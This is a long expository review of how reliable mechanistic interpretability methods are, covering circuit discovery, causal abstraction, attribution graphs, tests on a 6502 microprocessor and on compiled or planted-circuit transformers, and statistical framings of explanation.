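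Removing both nodes at once would expose the backup in either network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs. Testing every pair on one prompt is feasible for a model this small, but it would miss a function with two backups. There are 487,344 sets of three heads and about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of any size. Estimating total Sobol indices with a sample size of 1,000 would take 146,000 runs per prompt and wouldn't show which heads back each other up.

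### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations that pass the usual tests in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they tried every circuit and, for each one that worked perfectly, every way of reading its units as logic gates.

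They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. Working in the other direction, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms matched the network, in a total of 159 places.

Wider networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. These are undercounts, because the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of readings, but only up to four gates.

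Some of this abundance comes from describing the units as logic gates. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, giving 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. Describing it as a sum would remove the conflict. The 85 circuits are harder to dismiss this way because they involve different parts of the network.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are far from real language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They trained one larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They also set out a defence of non-unique explanations, which is that any explanation that lets us predict or control the network is good enough if that is our goal. This defence works for an engineer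 who wants to change an output, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which algorithm the network carries out.

### Circuits that depend on the sample and the settings

Researchers can't list every circuit in a real language model, but they can repeat the search for a circuit and check whether they find the same one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama with about a billion parameters. They used three tasks: greater-than, completing the sentences about Mary and John, and choosing a verb that agrees with its noun.

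They resampled each data set 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement, and used EAP-IG to search for a circuit each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, which is about what two circuits with ten edges each would score if they shared seven. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average of 0.80.

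Part of the instability comes from the network itself. Even exact patching effects varied between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half the mean in GPT-2 small. The EAP estimates varied much more relative to their mean, with a standard deviation that often exceeded it. Choosing a fixed set of edges then turns small differences in the averages into different circuits.

The choice of settings also mattered. The table shows four of the seven settings that Méloux and colleagues tried on the greater-than task with the instruction-following version of Llama. They compared the circuit from each setting with the "median" circuit among the seven.

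| Method and settings | Edges | Circuit error | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, summed scores, average activations as replacements | 28 | 0.19 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, summed scores, corrupted activations | 16 | 0.20 | 0.571 |
| EAP, summed scores, corrupted activations | 23 | 0.20 | 0.417 |
| EAP-IG, median scores, corrupted activations | 10 | 0.20 | 0.086 |

The circuits of 10 and 28 edges have an overlap of 0.086, which means they share three edges. Yet they match the model about equally well, so the circuit error gives no reason to prefer one over the other. On the sentences about Mary and John, the overlap fell to 0.071, but this is weaker evidence because all seven circuits for that task had already failed as explanations, disagreeing with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts.

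More prompts or better estimates might reduce the variation, so these results don't prove that the question has no unique answer. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, so a few important edges might stay the same while minor ones change. Méloux and colleagues leave open the possibility of such a stable "functional core". They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 when researchers resample the data.

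### Comparing circuits with random ones

Shi and colleagues tested six published circuits. Two belonged to networks that a compiler had built from a known program, and researchers had found the other four by studying trained language models. The tests check three properties:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than each other on a random prompt.
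- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** no edge is as dispensable as the edges of a random path that researchers add to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated sequences) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
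| Naming variables in code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are fairly strong evidence that these circuits are not exact descriptions. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence for a circuit, because it means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often it would miss one.

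Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of those in the Mary and John circuit with little loss. But both published circuits matched the model better than random circuits with 90 percent of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that the published circuits are "far from being random subnetworks". Researchers had found parts of the model specific to these tasks, but they had missed some relevant parts and included some irrelevant ones.

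One result casts doubt on judging a circuit by how much damage its removal does. In both tasks, patching the entire model with corrupted activations did less damage than patching the circuit alone. The effect disappeared when Shi and colleagues set activations to zero instead, so it seems to come from the replacement values rather than the circuit's importance.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

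Causal abstraction tests whether a network behaves like a proposed algorithm when someone changes an intermediate step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the approach as a safeguard against "just-so" stories about networks. It compares modern networks to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact in complicated ways, and notes that researchers have also applied causal abstraction to weather patterns and human brains.

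The bank clerk's rule from the loan example, "approve anyone who earns at least 50,000 dollars", reproduces all four decisions. Suppose the clerk also claims that unit B holds the income that the network uses. We can test this with an interchange intervention, which means running the network on one applicant while replacing unit B's activation with its value from another applicant's run. If we put Lena's value into Ruth's run, the rule predicts approval, but the network's decision is still to refuse. Over all 16 pairings of applicants, including each with themselves, the rule predicts the network's decision correctly only half the time. The correct algorithm, with its intermediate result in unit A, predicts all 16 correctly. The percentage of correct predictions is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

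In a real network, an intermediate result may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of those numbers between two runs, convert the list back into activations and run the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions. Most studies allow only linear maps, such as rotations.

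Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The most important is that each layer's activations still identify the input exactly. A sufficiently flexible map can then work out the input from the activations, calculate what the algorithm would do, and produce activations that lead the remaining layers to the right output, so researchers attribute to the network a computation that the map performed.

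The experiments show that training can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and sentences like the one about Mary and John to test an algorithm that first determines the order of the names. With a flexible map, accuracy on examples held out from the map's training reached 100 percent for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but one flexible map aligned it almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage. In a separate task, comparing pairs of inputs, a flexible map scored over 80 percent on a small network with random weights.

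Linear maps did not have this problem. They came close to perfect accuracy only in the trained language model, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. This is a good defence of results obtained with linear maps, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that they don't always. In the comparison task, with linear maps, the intermediate results seemed to become hard to access in the third layer, whereas flexible maps worked equally well in every layer. Where a step appears to happen can therefore depend on which maps a researcher allows.

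### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs combine circuits with the learned dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. Each graph shows how features might combine to produce the next word for a single prompt. Anthropic researchers introduced the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and applied them to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025).

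The researchers first fit a statistical model called a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of the network's MLP layers (the blocks between the attention layers) from their inputs. They then replace those layers with the transcoder. When they did this to an 18-layer model with their best transcoder, the modified model produced the same next word as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

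For a given prompt, the researchers make the substitute match the original model exactly by adding whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate "error" terms. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values from the original run. The exact match is not evidence for the graph, because these corrections guarantee it. With these quantities fixed, each feature's direct effect on a later feature is its activation multiplied by a weight. The researchers calculate these effects, discard the small ones, and group and label the remaining features by hand. They have not yet changed anything in the original model.

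The last step is to intervene on the original model. In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas came between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with features for California, its answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate representation of the state on that prompt. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the graph, because the researchers can't test every edge and other pathways may contribute.

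Much of the behaviour remains unexplained. The researchers estimated that the original graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The error terms have no interpretation, and the graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the model attended to one word instead of another. A later Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), began to explain this by breaking attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features.

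Removing or replacing a component shows how that change affects the network, but only for the prompts and replacement values that researchers test. If the component is an input, this can also show whether that input matters. It doesn't identify which training data led to the network's behavior. These interventions give better evidence about the steps a network carries out than probes or attributions do, because they can refute a proposed algorithm that matches every output of the unmodified network. But an algorithm that passes these tests may still be wrong, because several incompatible algorithms may pass them.

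## Testing the methods on systems whose workings are known

If several incompatible algorithms can pass the same intervention tests, a researcher can't tell from the tests alone whether a method has found the right one. One way to check is to apply the method to a system that people already understand, work out what someone without inside knowledge would conclude, and compare that with the real design. The loan network has served this purpose so far, but it has only two internal units, and anyone can read its algorithm straight from the weights. A harder test needs a system with thousands of parts that somebody understands completely.

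### A processor that runs video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, used the MOS 6502 as their test system. This processor ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and Atari's games console used a nearly identical version. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors (electronic switches). The team then used this wiring diagram to build a simulator that gives the state of every transistor at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

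Neuroscientists study what an animal does while they record from its brain. Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. They then ran several standard neuroscience analyses on the data.

They judged the results against what engineering students learn about processors. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. These parts include registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. A successful analysis would get someone unfamiliar with the chip part of the way to this description.

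### Breaking one transistor at a time

In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, started each game, and checked whether the processor drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(These published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

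The 6502 went on sale in 1975 and Donkey Kong appeared in 1981, so the chip's designers can't have built in a part for the game. Yet a neuroscientist who found a cell that an animal needs for one behaviour but not for two others might well call it specialised, and by the same reasoning some of the 186 transistors in the second row would be "Donkey Kong transistors".

The transistors do much simpler jobs. Suppose one of them carries a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth when the chip adds two numbers. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs this carry while starting up, breaking the transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other two games. The lesion correctly shows that the game needs the transistor, but it doesn't show what the transistor does. Hu and colleagues' distinction between causal relevance and causal role applies to the chip as much as to a network.

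The first row is also less informative than it looks. Forcing a transistor on has no effect if it would have been on anyway, much as giving unit A Jack's own value left Jack's score unchanged. Jonas and Kording tried only the "on" position, so some of the 1,565 transistors might have an effect when forced off. They also counted a transistor as having no effect if the fault appeared only after the first frame.

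### Watching the chip run

The other analyses only observe the chip. Neuroscientists often plot a "tuning curve", which shows how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a firing, and plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning. Jonas and Kording display five of these, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably appears because brightness and transistor activity both change as the game moves from one stage to the next. Unit B in the loan network correlates with the score for a similar reason.

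Correlations between pairs of transistors were also misleading, because they made the transistors look independent. In a sample of 64, most pairs were very weakly correlated, but the number of transistors that switched together was very different from what independent switches would produce. This can happen with as few as three parts. If two coins are tossed and a light is on only when they differ, any two of the three are independent, but any two together determine the third. Researchers have also found weak pairwise correlations alongside strong group patterns in real neural tissue, and often hope to learn from them how neurons interact. The chip produces a very similar pattern with simple switches, so the pattern reveals little about the mechanism behind it.

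Averaging the activity within each region of the chip produced rhythms that looked like brain waves and differed between regions. These rhythms were by-products of the computation and revealed little about how information moves through the chip.

Granger causality did somewhat better. It tests whether the past of one signal, X, helps predict another signal, Y, beyond what Y's own past can predict:

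G = ln(error variance using Y's past / error variance using the pasts of X and Y)

A value of zero means that X doesn't help. Jonas and Kording applied this measure to the averaged activity of five regions. The results correctly showed that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But they also falsely indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder during Donkey Kong, and they didn't show the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall.

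Despite its name, the measure shows only that one signal helps predict another. Suppose someone tosses a coin at every step, X displays the result one step later and Y displays it two steps later. X's past then predicts Y perfectly, although changing X would have no effect on Y. The measure compares predictions of Y made with and without X's past, and adding the coin's past results to both removes the mistake. Jonas and Kording used a version that corrects for the other recorded regions in this way, but it can't correct for influences from parts of the chip outside those five regions.

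Matrix factorisation gave the most accurate result. It starts with a table X that has a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and approximates it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

minimise ‖X − WH‖²

Each row of H is a signal that changes over time, and W records how much each signal contributes to each transistor's activity. When the method used six signals, one followed the processor's clock, another the opposite phase of the clock, and a third the line that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. All three are real signals in the processor, and the method found them without labels.

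Recognising the six signals took more knowledge of the chip. Jonas and Kording compared them with 25 known signals, giving 150 correlations, and had chosen six because that number gave the most interpretable results. Someone who didn't know the chip would have had six unlabelled curves. Even correctly identifying the clock would have revealed little about how the chip adds, because the clock ticks whatever the program is doing.

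Jonas and Kording also analysed the wiring diagram of one region of the chip. A clustering method sorted its transistors into types, including some that store a value and some that mostly invert a signal. These groups are meaningful, although the chip physically has only one type of transistor, but they don't come close to explaining how the chip works. Researchers who study neural networks likewise always start with the complete wiring.

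### From the chip to neural networks

A lack of data can't explain these failures, because the simulator was deterministic and Jonas and Kording could record and change everything in it. Researchers have the same access to a neural network, so in this respect the chip is more like a neural network than like a brain.

However, some of the failures are due to the experiments. The chip was only starting up games, so it never did much of what it can do. Jonas and Kording also had no way to isolate a single computation. They think the lesions would have been much more informative if the processor had kept repeating the same addition. Researchers can come closer to isolating one computation in a language model. In the greater-than task, for example, the clean and corrupted prompts differ only in a year, so patching tests a much narrower skill than starting a video game.

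The methods were also the standard ones of the time, and Jonas and Kording describe their study as a check on using them naively. They expect better results from methods that search explicitly for a hierarchy of parts, and note that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. The study therefore doesn't rule out using statistics to help confirm a good hypothesis about the chip.

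The chip is a harder test than a trained network in some ways and an easier one in others. It is harder because the instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, not in the processor, which can run any program written for it. Nobody could find the game's rules by studying the transistors alone. Training changes a network's weights to suit its tasks, so it makes more sense to look inside a network for parts that serve a particular task.

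On the other hand, a small team designed the chip out of modules with definite jobs, while nothing in a network's training favours a design people can understand. The chip also has little redundancy, as shown by the 1,560 lesions that each stopped every game. Language models often have backups, which makes single lesions harder to interpret. A method that fails on the chip because it can't handle interacting parts will probably have the same trouble with a network.

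These results are strong evidence against inferring a component's function from one standard analysis, but weaker evidence about what researchers can learn by combining controlled tasks, specific hypotheses and repeated interventions.

### Checking a method without knowing the answer

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that neuroscientists should test their tools on trained networks. Like brains, these networks consist of many units that work in parallel and combine weighted inputs, and they satisfy the assumptions of many neuroscience tools. *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding*, by Lindsay and David Bau, similarly argues that such tests would reveal the most about the tools themselves.

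Lindsay considers it partly an advantage that nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, even though this seems to make the network unsuitable as a test. Researchers who know the answer may credit a method with a discovery that really came from their own knowledge, as could happen with the clock signal in the processor. Tidy artificial examples also encourage methods that find only the kinds of mechanism people already expect.

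In place of a known answer, Lindsay proposes judging a method by whether it leads to successful experiments. She distinguishes four grades of result:

1. The analysis gives nothing that anyone can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition, but nothing definite enough to act on.
3. It suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the analysis suggested.

Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in pictures with various kinds of noise. A researcher uses a variant of principal component analysis to look for components of the activations that vary with the digit and others that vary with the noise. If the method finds them, it reaches the third grade. The researcher can then remove the noise components and run the rest of the network. If the network recognises more digits correctly, the method reaches the fourth grade. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose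 the tools and networks beforehand and publish every result, because otherwise readers hear only about the analyses that worked.

The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes how Lindsay's team found units in an image network that became active only for certain objects. This tuning was misleading, because when the team traced the flow of information, they discovered that the units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things.

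Lesions were more informative. Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained a network with more than 100 million parameters to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Disabling some units harmed its recognition of faces but not objects, and disabling others did the reverse. Damaging an early layer harmed both equally. This is better evidence of specialisation than the similar-looking Donkey Kong result, because the network acquired its weights by learning these two tasks. The lesions still don't show what the face units compute.

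Lindsay's highest grade is demanding, but a confirmed prediction can have more than one explanation. For example, even Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders would have earned that grade if judged only by their targeted edits to a language model. Such cases are a reason to keep looking for networks whose workings are known.

### Networks compiled from a program

One way to get a network whose workings are known is to write the algorithm first. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models.

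One of their programs computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the sequence x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled network works in two steps:

1. A block of units writes a 1 at each position that contains an x, and a 0 everywhere else.
2. An attention head averages these numbers over all the positions up to the current one.

The network has 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input, including the letter and its position, and the other two hold the results of the two steps. Because the compiler labels all 14, researchers can check exactly what an analysis keeps and loses.

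Lindner and colleagues used this to compare principal component analysis with a compression they trained to preserve the network's output and the activity of its layers. Both reduced the 14 activations to eight. The trained compression kept the information about x and the running fraction, and discarded the activations that mark a, b and c, which the program never uses. Principal component analysis didn't separate the used information from the unused.

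Variance is a poor guide here. If the four letters are equally common, the activation that marks the letter "a" has a variance of 1/4 × 3/4, or about 0.19. The running fraction varies less because it is an average, and its variance over a sequence of four letters is about 0.10. Ranking by variance alone therefore puts the network's output below an input that has no effect on it.

In a second experiment, compression made the compiler's labels partly wrong, even though the layers' weights were frozen and training could change only the compression. Lindner and colleagues compressed a network that sorts numbers, and the result still sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8. The original network had one activation for each possible position, and stored a number's target position by switching on the matching activation. The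 compressed network seems to have stored the target position as the size of a single activation.

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for a method. Each quantity in these networks has its own activations, so an analyst can often read the algorithm from them, and a method might succeed only because the quantities are separated this way. They also point out that a method might fail on compiled networks because it depends on some property of real networks that compiled ones lack.

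### Training a network to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test networks more realistic in *InterpBench*. They note that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, which is very unlike ordinarily trained networks. *InterpBench* contains 86 small transformers, each trained in a way that forced it to use a chosen algorithm. For 85 of them, the algorithm comes from a compiled program. The last uses a simplified version of the circuit that completes the sentences about Mary and John.

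The training builds on interchange interventions. Researchers assign each step of the algorithm to a component of the network. They then copy a component's activation from one run into another and penalise the network if its output differs from what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

This penalty leaves a gap. Suppose the algorithm is 3x + 2, and the network computes it with three components:

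- H = 3x + 2
- P = x
- Q = −x
- Output = H + P + Q

Only H belongs to the planned circuit. P and Q cancel out, so the output is correct, and swapping H between two runs always has the predicted effect. But if x is 1 and we copy P from a run where x is 2, the output changes from 5 to 6. P therefore affects the output, even though the planned circuit, which was supposed to serve as the answer key, leaves it out.

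Gupta and colleagues closed the gap by adding a second penalty, which applies whenever swapping a component outside the circuit changes the output. They trained their 16 main networks until each passed both kinds of swap test on every example in a separate validation set. In networks trained without the second penalty, some components outside the circuit had much larger effects than they should have.

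When a system's workings are known, researchers can count how many of the edges a method finds are correct and how many real edges it misses. Méloux and colleagues didn't know Llama's workings, so they couldn't tell which of their competing circuits was closer to the truth.

Gupta and colleagues compared five automatic methods. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) patches one edge at a time and discards the edge if the output hardly changes. Subnetwork probing trains switches that turn off as many parts of the network as possible while preserving the output. The researchers tested two versions of it, one that switches nodes and one that switches edges. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to estimate the effects of patching.

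ACDC clearly outperformed the version of subnetwork probing that switches nodes. The p-value was about 0.0004, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though a method can outperform another and still miss much of a circuit. An earlier comparison, without such an answer key, had been much less conclusive. EAP-IG was competitive with ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly, which fits the example of Ruth's income, where only EAP-IG gave the correct effect.

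### Planted algorithms and learned ones

Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that results on their networks carry over to ordinary ones. For each of 11 tasks, they compared their network with a compiled one and with an ordinary one, trained without a planted circuit. They used ACDC to reject components at various thresholds, replaced the rejected components' activations with averages, and measured the remaining accuracy. As the threshold changed, the accuracy of their networks followed that of the ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of the compiled ones did. This suggests that a discovery method behaves similarly on their networks and ordinary ones, at least for tasks this small, but it doesn't show that the ordinary networks contain the same circuits.

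The training also removes backups, which are one of the main difficulties with real networks. In the earlier network with two pathways, A = X, B = X and Y = A OR B, suppose the planted algorithm assigns its only step to A. If the input is 1 and we copy A from a run where the input is 0, the algorithm predicts an output of 0. But B keeps the output at 1, so training penalizes the network. It also penalizes the network if B becomes active only when A fails. Training that satisfies the interchange test therefore removes both kinds of backup, unless the planted algorithm includes them. GPT-2 small does have backups for the task about Mary and John, so a method that does well on the planted version hasn't been tested on this difficulty.

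The benchmark also leaves out superposition. Each network performs only one task and has too few features to need overlapping directions, so Gupta and colleagues excluded sparse autoencoders from their comparison. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial activations did have many overlapping features, but TopK recovered far fewer of them when some were much more common than others. A method that scores well on a simple planted example can therefore do much worse after a single change makes the example more realistic.

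Language models also do things that Tracr's programs can't express. The programs map a sequence to definite answers, whereas many components of a language model slightly raise or lower the probability of certain words. A method that finds every edge of a sorting program may still be poor at finding dozens of small contributions to one prediction.

Researchers usually learn more from a method's failure on planted algorithms than from its success. If plain EAP can't find a circuit that training has confined to known components, they have little reason to trust it where the computation is more spread out. ACDC and EAP-IG succeeded, so they are reasonable to try on a language model, but the circuits they find there still need testing.

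Researchers could instead check the methods against circuits already found in ordinary networks. These circuits are more realistic, but the existing explanations of them may be wrong. Lindner and colleagues cite induction heads, where later researchers had to amend the original explanation even for small networks with only attention layers.

The network that learned modular addition is a better example, because researchers checked their explanation by replacing parts of the network with an idealised version of the algorithm. Jonas and Kording mention the same standard for brains, where understanding a region would mean being able to replace it with an artificial part. Replacing parts of the modular addition network could even improve its performance, which Lindner and colleagues consider strong evidence that the explanation was correct. But the researchers had to work out the algorithm before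 they could build the replacement.

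## What statistical methods lack and how it might be supplied

Few explanations of a network come with a working replacement part to confirm them. For the rest, researchers need to know which failures they can fix with more care and which require a different kind of evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the failures into four kinds, and the table gives an example of each.

| Kind of failure | Example | Does more data of the same kind help? |
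|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A circuit's edges change when researchers resample the prompts | Yes |
| Misspecification (no allowed explanation fits well) | The best weighted sum of x₁, x₂ and x₃ accounts for only half the variance of x₁ + x₂·x₃ | No |
| Non-identifiability (several explanations fit equally well) | Either of two redundant pathways passes as the whole circuit | No |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe reads the bank's decisions from unit B, and a researcher reports that the network uses unit B | No |

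Suppose a circuit disagrees with the full model on 20 percent of prompts. An estimate of that share from 100 random prompts has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.004. The larger sample gives a very precise error rate, but it doesn't make the circuit more accurate, and the error rate still can't distinguish the circuit from another that is wrong equally often.

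A larger sample doesn't remove all estimation error, because some of it comes from random seeds and analysis settings. Research groups have analysed the same brain-imaging data to answer the same question and got different results. Collecting more scans would not have settled which analysis to use, so the groups would have had to report how much the result varied across reasonable analyses.

According to *The Dead Salmons*, comparisons with random networks can address much of the mismatch between measurements and claims. But they may not reveal the mistake about unit B, which takes an intervention to detect.

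Non-identifiability has two sources, underspecification and overdetermination. Underspecification, where many models fit the same observations, mainly affects probes, attributions and sparse autoencoders, and researchers can reduce it by allowing fewer kinds of explanation. Overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the behaviour, mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery, and researchers can reduce it by intervening in more ways.

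*The Dead Salmons* cites, as an example of underspecification, images altered so that a network's output stays the same but its attribution map changes arbitrarily. This example is less decisive than the one about redundant pathways, because an altered image is a different input and the network's slope there may really be different.

### Questions, candidate explanations and errors

To make these problems visible, *The Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a simpler model that has to answer questions about the network. Researchers choose a distribution of questions μ, a class of allowed explanations E, and a measure of error D. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

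L(e) = average over questions q from μ of D(network's answer to q, answer from e)

For the loan network, let the allowed explanations be three rules, with income and debt in tens of thousands of dollars:

- Approve if income is at least 5.
- Approve if the applicant lives in the south.
- Approve if income − 2 × debt is at least 1.

If the questions are the decisions on Ruth, Omar, Lena and Jack, and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, all three rules have a risk of zero. We can then add a northern applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 1, whom the network approves. If all five questions are equally likely, the first two rules have a risk of 0.2 and the third still has a risk of zero. The task is now identifiable, because only one allowed explanation has the lowest risk.

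If the researcher had allowed only the first two rules, the lowest possible risk, called the residual risk, would have been 0.2. A high residual risk is a sign that the class doesn't contain a good explanation.

When some allowed explanation fits perfectly, adding questions can narrow the set of perfect explanations but removing them can't, so a researcher can't get a unique answer by asking fewer questions. Allowing fewer explanations can produce one, since a list with only one entry always has a unique best explanation. *The Dead Salmons* doesn't forbid this, but it asks researchers to report the list so that readers can treat it as an assumption.

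Many existing tests fit this description. Probe accuracy measures how well a weighted sum of activations predicts labels. The usual circuit test measures what the network outputs when everything outside the circuit is switched off. Interchange-intervention accuracy equals 1 − L if every swap is equally likely and a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the similar point that mechanistic explanations are always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples.

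For a paper on the greater-than circuit, the framework would require the following:

- The prompts, the interventions, the allowed circuits and the error measure.
- The risk of the best circuit, and all the circuits that the evidence can't distinguish from it.
- How the result changes with new samples, settings and random seeds.
- The same analysis on a suitable null model.
- Whether the paper claims to describe the network, predict its behaviour or identify its mechanism, and which alternatives remain.

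Much of this takes little computation, since researchers can resample activations they have already stored. They also don't need to write out the formula, as long as they can state the three choices when asked.

A Bayesian version gives each explanation a probability. If the three loan rules start at 1/3 each, the four original decisions leave those probabilities unchanged, because all three rules predict them. The decision on the fifth applicant then raises the third rule's probability to 1. Researchers could use such probabilities to choose the experiment most likely to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

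The framework is not meant for exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses, or for studies of what users understand. It also doesn't identify which interventions would distinguish between explanations of a large network. We could easily pick the fifth applicant because we already knew the rule.

### Explanations as summaries of a function

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that attributions and similar explanations are already statistics, and that researchers have expected too much of them. Just as a mean reduces a data set to one number, an attribution method reduces a function, a distribution of inputs and a particular input to a short list of numbers. Either result is useful only if it clearly connects to a question someone wants to answer.

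Some explanations have such a connection. One is the closest input that gets a different decision:

choose z to minimise |z₁ − x₁| + |z₂ − x₂|, where z and x get different decisions

For Ruth, this is the application with a debt of 15,000 dollars, because lowering her debt by 1 is a smaller change than raising her income by 2. This answers Ruth's question about what would have to change, but Omar can't tell from it what to do.

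Bordt and colleagues find that attributions lack this clarity. Many methods are meant to show which features are important, but they often give different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. By contrast, mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions of a computable function that turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that the definitions captured the intuitive idea.

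Another way to justify a statistic is to list the properties it should have and prove that only one formula has them. Shapley values have such a proof, but it leaves open the choice of value function, which decided whether Ruth's district got any credit.

Bordt and colleagues also recommend measuring a property directly when a good measure exists. If a regulator wants to know whether a bank's approval rates differ by district, the bank should calculate those rates instead of inferring them from SHAP scores. They doubt that benchmarks can settle what an explanation means. They compare this to using a benchmark to choose between the mean and the median, which measure different things about incomes.

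*The Dead Salmons* accepts this view for questions that observation can answer, but objects that a claim such as "this component carries out this step" is about interventions. Bordt and colleagues' main definition depends only on the function from inputs to outputs, so it assigns the same statistics to a network that doubles Ruth's debt and one that subtracts it twice. They also mention a broader definition that depends on the network's parameters, under which even the result of an ablation could count as a statistic.

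The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear. But calling an ablation result a statistic doesn't establish what it shows about the network. The researcher still has to state what they changed, what stayed fixed, and which other explanations predict the same result.

### Claims that have to hold elsewhere

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers need causal inference if they want their claims to hold beyond the inputs they tested. A researcher should first name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as how much altering certain activations changes refusal. The researcher should then state which explanations fit the evidence equally well.

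Their best argument is that many findings have failed in new settings. Researchers have edited a fact in a language model, then got the old answer when they rephrased the question. Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can be too strong or too weak on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can't predict such failures if they know only that a method worked. If they also know that it depends on, say, sentiment and topic varying separately, they can check whether the two vary separately in the new data.

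Different uses require different levels of detail. A linear classifier works just as well after a reversible linear transformation mixes the activations, because the classifier can undo the mixing. Researchers may need only the group of directions related to a concept for steering, but they need to identify individual directions to edit individual facts.

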